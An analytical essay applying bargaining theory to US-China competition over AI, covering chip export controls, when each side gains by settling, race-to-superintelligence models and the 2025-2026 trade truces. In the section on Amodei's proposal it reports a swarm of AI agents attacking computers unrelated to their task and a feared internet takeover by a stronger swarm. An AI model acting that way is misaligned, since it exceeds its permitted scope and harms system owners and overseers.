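The long-run outcome depends on how much a little more territory improves a country's odds of winning. If it improves them a lot, the country that starts ahead gradually takes nearly everything. If it improves them only slightly, the concessions slow down and the two countries settle near an even balance.

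War can occur in this model when a small concession produces a sudden jump in strength. Fearon's example is territory on the far side of a river or a mountain range. The country that gained the territory would have to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, and its rival wouldn't believe the promise. The Soviet Union's attack on Finland in 1939 may have had this cause. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

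Fearon's 1996 calculations imply that if governments care enough about the future, a jump of any size in the rising country's chance of winning can lead to war. Powell traced this to an assumption that the costs of war become trivial when governments are very patient. If war instead destroys a tenth of the benefits regardless of patience, the jump must be at least 11 percentage points, and if it destroys a fifth, at least 25.

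Finished chips look like ordinary land in this model. Washington can license them by the thousand and choose which types to allow, so each batch changes the balance only slightly. We would therefore expect long haggling over quantity and quality, with each side gaining or giving up a little at a time. Chips are also easier to concede than land, because they lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, and the seller can stop supplying replacements.

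Allowing China to buy EUV lithography machines, which export controls now prevent, would be closer to a concession that shifts power abruptly. One machine would not close the gap in chipmaking, but a licence to buy them could end a limit that no number of finished chips would remove. High-bandwidth memory falls between the machines and finished chips. Each stack adds about as much as the last, but an unlimited supply would let Huawei make many times more chips. A government following Fearon's reasoning would therefore be most reluctant to sell the machines and most flexible about finished chips.

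It is less clear how much extra chips would shift the balance of AI strength. Advances in AI take such large increases in computing power that a buyer with 10% more chips gains little, which resembles the case in which concessions slow down and the sides settle. But if stronger models greatly speed up the research that produces the next models, a small lead in chips could grow into a large lead in AI, and the leading side would have much more reason to refuse to sell any chips.

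### Laboratory tests

Historical cases are hard to use as tests because several causes operate at once and governments don't record what they would have done under other conditions. Researchers have therefore run laboratory experiments, paying participants according to how well they bargained.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had players divide a resource over repeated rounds while their bargaining strength changed, and he varied how likely the game was to continue. The more likely it was to continue, the more often players ended with wasteful outcomes. Tingley's model had led him to expect this, because a longer future gives the side that is losing strength more to lose by waiting. Social scientists often expect a longer future to help people cooperate instead, because anyone who cheats can be punished later.

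*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) describes a two-stage game close to the mine example. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights. The rising player's chance of winning increases between the stages. Declining players started fewer wars when this increase was smaller and when the rising player could commit itself in advance. The effect of commitment is good evidence that distrust of later offers caused some of the fighting. High costs of fighting almost eliminated the wars in some versions of the game.

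Abbink and colleagues also found that wars became less likely when players could communicate or met repeatedly. Under a strict reading of the theory, talk should help little, since a rising player has every reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise. But people in the laboratory seem to give such promises some weight. The finding on repetition seems to conflict with Tingley's, probably because the two experiments changed different things. In Tingley's, a longer future raised the value of what the declining player would lose. In Abbink's, players who met again for a new game could reward or punish what the other did last time.

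The participants in experiments like these are usually students playing for modest sums. The experiments can show whether people facing the theory's payoffs tend to act as it implies, and which rule changes affect their behavior, but not how a government with advisers, elections and years to deliberate would act. A more serious limit on applying the results to AI is that the experimenter announces how far power will shift and guarantees that the winner keeps the prize. Analysts' estimates of Huawei's output in a single year differ severalfold, and nobody can guarantee what a country would gain by winning an AI race.

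### What acting now would achieve in AI

If Washington and Beijing don't reach an agreement on AI, they will likely keep racing and denying each other chips or minerals. War is possible, but failed trade talks don't usually lead to it. This weakens Powell's second premise, that a side can use its power now to lock in a share of future benefits. A country that wins a war for a mine keeps the mine, but one that refuses to sell chips this year has to decide again next year, when its rival may be making more of its own.

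Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a similar objection to the theory itself in *The Armed Peace*. They point out that a shift in power can explain why a war begins only if fighting removes the commitment problem. Otherwise, the two sides face the same problem when the fighting stops.

In the steep version of the mine example, suppose that acting now gets the declining country 90% of this year's production, less its $10 million in costs, but only some chance of keeping 90% next year. If lock-in fails, it gets the $40 million next year that it would have had anyway. Over the two years, settling brings it $140 million, while acting now brings $120 million if lock-in fails and $170 million if it succeeds. Acting now is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of lock-in is above 40%.

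In AI competition, a much smaller chance could be enough to justify acting, because racing and denial cost less than war and the benefits may last a long time. If each side's costs were $2 million instead of $10 million, a 21% chance would be enough. If costs stayed at $10 million but the mine produced $100 million a year for ten more years after this one, and a single victory could secure all of it, a chance of about 3% would be enough. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power for decades could therefore refuse to settle even if it thinks lock-in is unlikely.

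The likelihood of lock-in depends on the advantage. The American lead in models can't secure much by itself, since each new capability stays exclusive for about half a year. Export controls could keep China short of computing power until late in the decade, but that would delay China without holding it back permanently. If China cut its gallium exports, it would lock in even less, because other countries would have a reason to build refineries. For these advantages, the commitment problem gives the United States and China a reason to prefer short agreements that neither has to trust for long, but little reason to attack.

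The exception would be an AI system powerful enough to settle the contest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 article to this case. It finds a significant risk of war before one country develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, mainly because of commitment problems. The reasoning is sound if both governments expect such a system to give its owner lasting control, but they have much less reason to fight over who gets it first if they expect a rival to match it within a year.

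Even without lock-in, distrust can reduce the value of an agreement. Powell describes a country that can deter its rival only by paying for a large military every year, and that may come to prefer a war that would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." Similarly, a government that expects its rival to abandon an AI agreement will want to keep its laboratories and data centres ready to resume the race. The more each side spends on staying ready, the less it saves from the agreement.

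Leaders also have interests of their own. Powell shows that a leader may choose conflict even when the country as a whole would gain from settling, if conflict improves the leader's chance of staying in office. Rival domestic factions could in principle share the gains from peace, but the faction that expects to benefit can't commit to compensating the other. An American or Chinese leader who feared looking weak for conceding chips or minerals might reject terms that were good for the country.

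### Whether a much stronger country could bind itself

China is the rising side over the next decade because its chip industry is growing. In AI models, the United States could be the rising side if one of its companies made a breakthrough that China could not quickly copy. Patell and Guest (2026) consider this case in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use much stronger AI to threaten their survival, so that those countries would have less reason to take preventive action.

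The fear is that one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. In the mine example, this would be lock-in with a probability close to one. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI can provide such an advantage, because the country would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack, including a nuclear one, to a level it could accept. But a rival that wrongly believed the advantage was coming might still act. Patell and Guest also note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, so Beijing may not draw a sharp line between American companies and the American government.

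An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the United States might gain so much power that the penalties for breaking the promise no longer mattered. A financial penalty that would deter an American government today, for example, might look trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that the people making decisions will change, and even the same people may want different things once domination is within reach. Beijing could therefore doubt the promise even if it believed that the present administration was sincere.

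Leaders usually make a promise believable by ensuring that they would be punished for breaking it. A president can pledge restraint in public, so that voters and allies will punish a reversal. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to gain. Other governments usually punish one another by withholding cooperation later, which would do little to a country that no longer needed it.

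A more reliable method would be for the United States to give up the ability to threaten its rivals' survival, or make that ability very hard to use. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. These guarantees correspond to Fearon's suggestion that a rising state can give away some of the sources of its strength, and they don't require trust because the United States would have no tempting option left to resist. But the measures that might work best depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet. In the hardest case, where everyone is certain that only the United States will acquire this ability, Patell and Guest think a believable commitment would be difficult and would need both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

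The real situation is less extreme, which makes reassurance easier. Beijing can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Beijing might also expect to catch up, and American restraint would then need to last only until it did. A promise only has to make the chance of being locked out small enough that waiting looks better than acting, though the mine example suggests that this chance would have to be much smaller if Beijing thought the loss would be permanent. Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and much of the disagreement is about whether any country could gain an advantage that its rivals would never recover from.

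## When each side gains by waiting

Even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other to keep an agreement, each would have to decide when to sign one. A government that waits may be able to demand more later, but it goes without the agreement's benefits in the meantime. A simple model shows how these two effects compare.

### Signing now or in three years

Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 100 points to the two countries together. Each gets its disagreement point, which is what it would have without an agreement, plus half the surplus. In three years the American chip lead will have lost some of its value, so the American disagreement point will be lower and the Chinese one higher.

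| | Today | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| American disagreement point | 50 | 40 |
| Chinese disagreement point | 20 | 30 |
| Surplus | 30 | 30 |
| American share of the agreement | 65 | 55 |
| Chinese share of the agreement | 35 | 45 |

These numbers are only illustrations, though the direction of the shift fits the forecasts that China's chip supply will improve from about 2028.

The United States would rather sign today, however patient it is, because it would get 10 points less by waiting. China's choice depends on how much it minds waiting. If it values a benefit 10% less for each year of delay, 45 points in three years are worth 32.8 points today, less than the 35 it can have now, so it signs. If it doesn't mind waiting, it holds out for the 45. At a discount of about 8% a year, the two choices are equally good for China.

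A government can discount a later agreement for reasons other than impatience. China's leaders might fear that the next American president won't offer one, or that an American breakthrough will make the terms worse.

In the model, the two sides divide 100 points once. If the agreement instead brought 100 points every year, China would also lose something in each year it waited. If the terms stayed fixed after signing and the disagreement points shifted in equal yearly steps, China would get 70 points instead of 105 over three years without an agreement. After that it would get 10 points a year more than if it had signed at the start, so it would need three and a half years to recover the 35 it had lost. China would gain from waiting only if the agreement mattered for more than six and a half years, which is a long time in AI. Over ten years, China would gain 35 points by waiting and the United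 States would lose 125, a combined loss of 90.

China would have no reason to wait if the agreement ran for only three years. It could take 35 points a year now and then bargain again from its stronger position.

### The price of a fading lead

Washington can't get 65 points just by hurrying, because China can wait three years to sign and get 45. If Beijing foresees this and doesn't mind waiting, it will refuse anything less than 45 today, and Washington will get 55 whether it signs now or later. Similarly, a car dealer who knows that a new model comes out next month won't pay much more for the old one today than he expects it to be worth then.

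| China's discount for each year of delay | What 45 points in three years are worth to China today | Most the United States can get today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 55 |
| 5% | 38.6 | 61.4 |
| 8% | 35 | 65 |
| 10% | 32.8 | 65 |

In the last row China would accept slightly less than 35, but the even split of the surplus already gives it that much.

The declining side therefore gains by settling early if delay hurts its rival or if the rival misjudges the trend. If Beijing wrongly believed that the split of 65 to 35 would last, it would accept 35 points today even if it didn't mind waiting, and Washington would gain 10 points. Washington could not gain this way in 1946, because Stalin already expected to break the atomic monopoly.

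A government that presses for a quick signature also reveals that it expects to do worse later. If Beijing had misjudged the trend, it might correct its mistake after seeing Washington rush.

### When the two sides disagree about the trend

Each government may think time favours itself or its rival. Suppose anyone who thinks time favours the United States expects disagreement points of 60 and 15 in three years, and therefore a split of 72.5 to 27.5. Anyone who thinks time favours China expects the split of 55 to 45. If neither government minds waiting, each will insist today on at least the share it expects later.

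| Washington thinks time favours | Beijing thinks time favours | Least Washington accepts | Least Beijing accepts | Total | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 72.5 | 45 | 117.5 | Both delay |
| United States | United States | 72.5 | 27.5 | 100 | Beijing asks for talks, and Washington is in no hurry |
| China | China | 55 | 45 | 100 | Washington asks for talks, and Beijing is in no hurry |
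| China | United States | 55 | 27.5 | 82.5 | Both want to settle |

When both sides are optimistic, their demands add up to more than there is to divide. This obstacle differs from the commitment problem because it would exist even if each side trusted the other completely. It is also easier to overcome, because new evidence could change one side's forecast. It would also help if both governments valued later gains less. If they discounted future gains by a little more than 5% a year, the two demands would fit within 100 points today.

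When both sides agree about the trend, only the division they expect in three years will satisfy them. The side losing strength will ask for talks, but the other has no reason to finish them until delay starts to harm it.

When both are pessimistic, there are 17.5 points of room for a deal. But each wants to hide its pessimism, because a rival who knew of it would demand more. Neither may want to ask for talks first. A regular dialogue helps here because the two sides meet without either having to ask.

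The evidence on chips gives both governments reason for optimism, because the absolute gap in computing power is growing even as China moves towards meeting its own needs. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes this gap as apparently widening. Beijing seems to take a longer view. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Chinese authorities accept worse chips for a time because they prefer this to depending permanently on the United States.

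If these two views represent those of their governments, the most likely result is that both sides will wait. But American optimism is conditional. Anthropic also warns that the chance to secure a large lead may not last long, and it expects China to catch up if Washington does not tighten its controls.

### How soon decisive AI might arrive

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The level that matters here is a system powerful enough to decide the contest between the United States and China, which many writers identify with superintelligence. If such a system arrives soon, the United States benefits from its lead in chips before that lead fades.

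Suppose that a decisive American system arriving within three years would give the United States 90 of the 100 points and China 10. If none arrives, the split in three years is 55 to 45, as before. With a 10% chance of arrival, the United States can expect 58.5 points from waiting and would rather take 65 today. With a 50% chance it can expect 72.5, so it waits, while China, which can expect only 27.5, should want to sign now. The United States does better by waiting when the chance is above about 29%.

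This threshold depends heavily on how much a decisive system would give the United States. If it gave only 70 points, because China could soon copy it, the United States would need a chance of about 67% to justify waiting. A government can therefore expect very powerful AI within a few years and still have good reason to settle now.

Published forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. The Wall Street Journal opinion piece *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science by 2027. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, when China will probably still be short of chips. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum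 and Dung, 2026) cites that survey but notes that many people now expect such AI within a decade. If it arrives in 2047, today's chip lead will have lost its value long before then.

American arguments over chip exports often depend on these dates. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that export policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or reach a plateau. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that progress had levelled off by February, so strict controls would only cut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

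The conditional part of the Brookings argument still holds, but its claim about a plateau now looks wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, benefits if people think its technology is powerful, though he uses the claim to argue for slowing down.

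The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, rejects the idea of a decisive date and says that a country gains more from using a technology across its economy than from inventing it first. If that is right, Washington gains nothing by waiting for a decisive system, and its chip lead loses value while it waits.

The two governments may also expect decisive AI at different times. If Washington thinks it is close and Beijing thinks it is far away, each will think time favours it, and both will delay. There is some evidence for this pattern. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that China is racing almost entirely to people connected with the United States.

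But Chinese views may be changing. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If Beijing came to expect decisive American AI systems within a few years, it would have stronger reasons both to settle and to race.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits on the pace of progress, with government help. The United States and its allies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express, the essay describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

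Amodei made his proposal partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked computers unrelated to their task. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei also wants to keep the American lead. He called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to the world (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

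Amodei hopes that slowing down could add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. That is longer than the American lead. If American companies lost a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, an American lead of six or seven months would become a Chinese lead of about half a year. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

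The limit is probably looser than this arithmetic suggests, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk estimates that copying halves their lag, so this effect could be large. It is hard to predict, though, because Chinese companies might respond by doing more research of their own.

Anthropic's plan is to enlarge the American lead first. Its *2028* paper estimates that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the slowdown Amodei wants. This would be a form of lock-in, since a temporary advantage in chips would produce a longer lead in models. American companies could then use some of that lead to work on safety. Anthropic also expects talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

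The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed something similar in 2024. He wanted the United States to race ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe, while negotiating an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that Washington would treat safety as important once it was ahead. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

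The model also implies that Beijing should want to settle early if it expects its position to get much worse as American companies build a bigger lead. Washington must therefore turn down the terms that its strategy makes Beijing willing to offer now if it wants to negotiate from strength later. Waiting makes sense if Washington expects still better terms, but Washington risks losing everything if the controls fail or a dangerous system arrives first.

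### Replies to Amodei

Several replies concern the conflict between asking China to cooperate and trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that Beijing will ask what cooperation on safety looks like while Washington restricts China's access to chips. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

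Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks the case for export controls may be sound but that Amodei should not have put it at the centre of a proposal for partnership. He would begin with what both countries stand to lose. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself look aggressive to another. If the Chinese government reads the controls as preparation for domination, it may decide that waiting is too risky and race instead of settling.

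In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how large a lead would have to be, and how long it would have to last, to produce military domination. The value of waiting depends on the answer. In the model, lowering the winner's share from 90 points to 70 more than doubled how likely a decisive system had to be to justify waiting.

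Other critics question Amodei's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting a company that is winning the race set its pace. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had noted that an earlier Anthropic call to slow down came days after the company reportedly filed to go public. A freeze benefits the leader because rivals stop catching up. This gives Beijing a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, even if they are right.

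### Americans who would deny China chips or sell them

President Trump rejects any slowdown. KPBS reports that he described calls for one as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Many of his critics in Washington also oppose concessions and would restrict chips more than he has. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, called for a complete ban on selling advanced chips there, according to MacCarthy. Chris McGuire, the former official who disputed Huang's account of the chip gap, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

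Anthropic argued for denying China chips well before it called for slowing down. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called export controls more important than ever after DeepSeek nearly matched some American models at lower cost. Clark (2025), testifying to Congress for the company, said the controls had slowed China's chip production "during a critical window". Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

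Most of these arguments about how to keep a lead leave open what Washington should eventually ask for in return. Denial can improve a later bargain if it lowers China's disagreement point or slows its rise. If the controls kept the disagreement points at 50 and 20 for three more years, Washington would still get 65 points at the end, but both countries would have gone without an agreement in the meantime. The controls would be worthwhile only if they substantially improved the American position.

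Opponents of denial think the lead will fade whatever Washington does. MacCarthy argues that export controls only help Beijing push its companies towards Chinese chips. The Internet Governance Project says the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cut the market value of the affected American companies by $158 billion, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese companies they target. The estimate covers losses to investors and leaves out any gain in security, but it does suggest that denial costs more the longer Washington waits.

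On this view, it makes sense to sell chips while Chinese companies still want them. The administration's January 2026 rules allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, with the government collecting 25% of the price. Such sales bring in revenue before the American lead fades, but they also give up some of the leverage Washington could have used to seek limits on AI development. If the American government expects its lead to fade, it has as much reason to trade chips for a treaty as for money.

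### Arguments for settling early

The clearest public argument that China should want an early agreement comes from a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who argued that because China lags in computing power and chipmaking, it has more reason to accept a pause today than it will in two years. In the model, this holds for a government that minds waiting, but a patient government that expects to catch up would wait two years and then ask for more.

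Another reader replied that China might start cheating a few years into a pause. By the time the United States caught the cheating and resumed work, much of the American lead might be gone. The model leaves out this risk of settling early. If American companies stopped while Chinese companies worked in secret, the agreement would speed up the decline in the American position.

Most people who favour a pause want a mutual one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, even Pause AI, a campaign group at the far end of the debate, mainly asks for a pause under an international treaty that China would also sign. The United States could also prepare for a mutual pause on its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation, and that most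 of the same methods would work for an international agreement.

Chinese officials have mostly argued about terms. They say they want cooperation but reject limits on Chinese access to chips. The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on the AI industry. Their warnings focus on American systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that certain countries can now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, which he called a serious risk to China's infrastructure.

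Chinese institutions also seem to take the shared dangers more seriously than before. MacCarthy writes that a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator has published a report on AI safety that uses Western terms for the risks. He thinks China is ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control of AI in the talks due before the November summit in Shenzhen. Agreeing to discuss these risks could change how much Beijing thinks it would lose by waiting, though it doesn't commit Beijing to an early settlement.

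### When delay endangers both

A danger to both countries reduces the value of future gains, just as impatience does. Suppose that each year without an agreement brought a 10% chance that an unsafe system would destroy everything the two could have shared. China's 45 points in three years would then be worth 32.8 today, so China would sign. An annual risk slightly above 5% would be enough to make two optimistic governments settle.

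The agreement would have this full effect only if it removed the danger. If it cut a yearly risk from 10% to 5%, China would be in about the same position as if it discounted by 5%, and it would wait. A vague agreement that let training continue much as before would give neither government a strong reason to hurry.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study the shared danger with a formal model. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers that the paper treats as very uncertain. The choice depends on four things:

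- the gap in ability between the leader and the laggard
- how much the winner gains over the loser
- how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race
- how uncertain the states are about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

The model produces four possible situations. In the first, both states pause because they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. In the second, both race because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In the third, each would pause if it could be sure the other would too. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this case subversion.

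Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly equal, because a small shortcut on safety could decide the winner. If the American lead shrinks towards parity, both governments may therefore find restraint harder later than now, which gives both a reason to settle early. Anthropic similarly fears that companies in a close race would release models without proper tests, but it concludes that the American lead should grow. The model doesn't show which response is better, because each state in it decides only once. It also hasn't been peer reviewed.

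Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier. The New Indian Express notes that American leaders have described the prize as the largest possible. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China led. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this winner-takes-all view raises the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan.

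The shared danger has much less effect when only one government believes in it. Suppose Washington sees a 50% chance of a decisive American system within three years and, following Roussel and colleagues, a 15% chance that such a system would end in catastrophe. Even if a catastrophe were no worse than getting nothing, waiting would be worth about 66 points to Washington, down from 72.5. But if Beijing thinks decisive AI is far off, it thinks the danger is too, and still insists on 45 points. Washington would accept the remaining 55 only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 143 points worse than getting nothing, which is more than the whole agreement is worth.

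If Beijing shared Washington's forecast, both would prefer today's split of 65 to 35 once a catastrophe was more than 10 points worse than getting nothing. Persuading Beijing that dangerous systems are close would therefore do more to bring about an agreement than raising alarm in Washington alone. But Beijing knows American negotiators gain from persuading it, since a worried rival accepts worse terms. Evidence from accidents, especially if Chinese experts can examine it, would be harder to dismiss than an American executive's essay. The two governments could share some of it over the direct line for AI incidents that they agreed on in September.

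The New Indian Express reads Amodei's essay as a response to subversion. Amodei assumes that China will not stop, and he asks Washington to restrict its chips to keep it from catching up. The newspaper objects that subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that fewer chips would not increase that fear. The objection goes too far, because computing power is part of the gap in ability that Roussel and colleagues measure. A laggard with fewer chips has less chance of overtaking a leader that pauses, and so less reason to race. But the controls reduce what Beijing could gain by racing without making it any more afraid of losing control of AI. If it thinks that danger is remote, it may keep building its own chips and wait.

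## How Washington and Beijing bargained in 2025 and 2026

From the spring of 2025 to the end of 2026, the American and Chinese governments bargained mostly over trade. They exchanged tariff cuts, mineral licences, farm purchases and pauses in new export controls, usually for a year or less at a time. They did not bargain over limits on AI development, so the record is only indirect evidence about an AI agreement. But it shows which advantages each government was willing to trade, which it held back, and how long it would commit.

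### Rare earths and the H20

In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's tighter restrictions on chip technology. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, and Beijing put seven rare earths under export control, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

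The same month, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling Chinese buyers the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of an arrangement on rare-earth magnets. Trump played down the concession, calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying China already had the equivalent, as PC Gamer's *Trump says Nvidia's 'super-duper advanced' Blackwell AI chips* reported in August.

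Washington was in more of a hurry than Beijing. China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). If Trump was right about the H20 chip, he gave up something with little value left. Beijing gave up less, because it could slow magnet exports again at any time and the United States would need years to replace the magnets. The White House also renewed its suspension of the highest tariffs on Chinese goods, saying in its August *Fact Sheet* (2025) that this was necessary to keep the talks going.

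### The Busan truce

The next round began when the United States extended the reach of an export blacklist. The restrictions had applied only to foreign companies listed by name, but the Affiliates Rule extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths.

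Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and shelved both measures for a year. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (November 2025), Washington also cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and kept its higher tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026. Beijing dropped its retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028.

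Much of what the two sides gave up at Busan had not existed in August, so they lost little by shelving it. But the episode probably strengthened Beijing's bargaining position, because Beijing had responded to an American technology rule within days and got Washington to suspend the rule.

The two governments also seem to have understood the mineral terms differently. The White House said China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal" of every mineral control imposed since 2023. But in May 2026 the April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting exports of some rare earths, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). Beijing had paused its newest restrictions but kept an older set that it could tighten or loosen licence by licence.

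### H200s for reluctant buyers

In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 but a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell. Washington asked for a share of the price but did not ask China for any concession on AI.

Beijing had already been steering its companies away from Nvidia. In September 2025 China's internet regulator barred some of the largest technology firms from buying another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and officials later told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from domestic makers. That autumn, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said Beijing had made it "very clear that they don't want Nvidia to be there right now", according to PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States'*. A year later Trump admitted that Nvidia had not sold many H200s.

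Only Nvidia was in a hurry, because the H200 was losing value every month. Beijing was willing to do without the chip, which makes the American chip lead a weaker bargaining asset than the gap in computing power implies, at least for chips that Washington is willing to sell. Chinese companies kept renting better American chips abroad, however, so Beijing was not willing to do without all of them.

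Trump held back Blackwell throughout. In August 2025 he said he might allow a version with 30–50% of its performance removed. In a November interview, just after Busan, he ruled out selling the most advanced chips to any other country. PC Gamer, reporting on the interview, added that Blackwell had apparently not come up in the truce talks.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a core part of his tariffs, including those on China. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the two governments appear to have settled how he would restore them. Trump therefore arrived with a weaker threat than he had at Busan.

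The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit lists Chinese purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods through 2028, along with two new bodies to manage trade and investment. It says that China will address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and does not mention chips. Chinese officials left minerals out of their own summaries, which The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* takes as a sign that Beijing wanted to stay free to decide how much to ship. Beijing was willing to make multiyear commitments on soybeans and aircraft but not on the minerals that gave it leverage.

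The truce covered only the measures it named, and each side kept adding new ones. In August 2026 China tightened its reviews of drone parts going to the United States and opened its first national security investigation into imports, aimed at office printers and copiers. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents these as responses to American restrictions on goods ranging from cotton to AI chips.

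On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months past its original end. He told Fox News that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he complained that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

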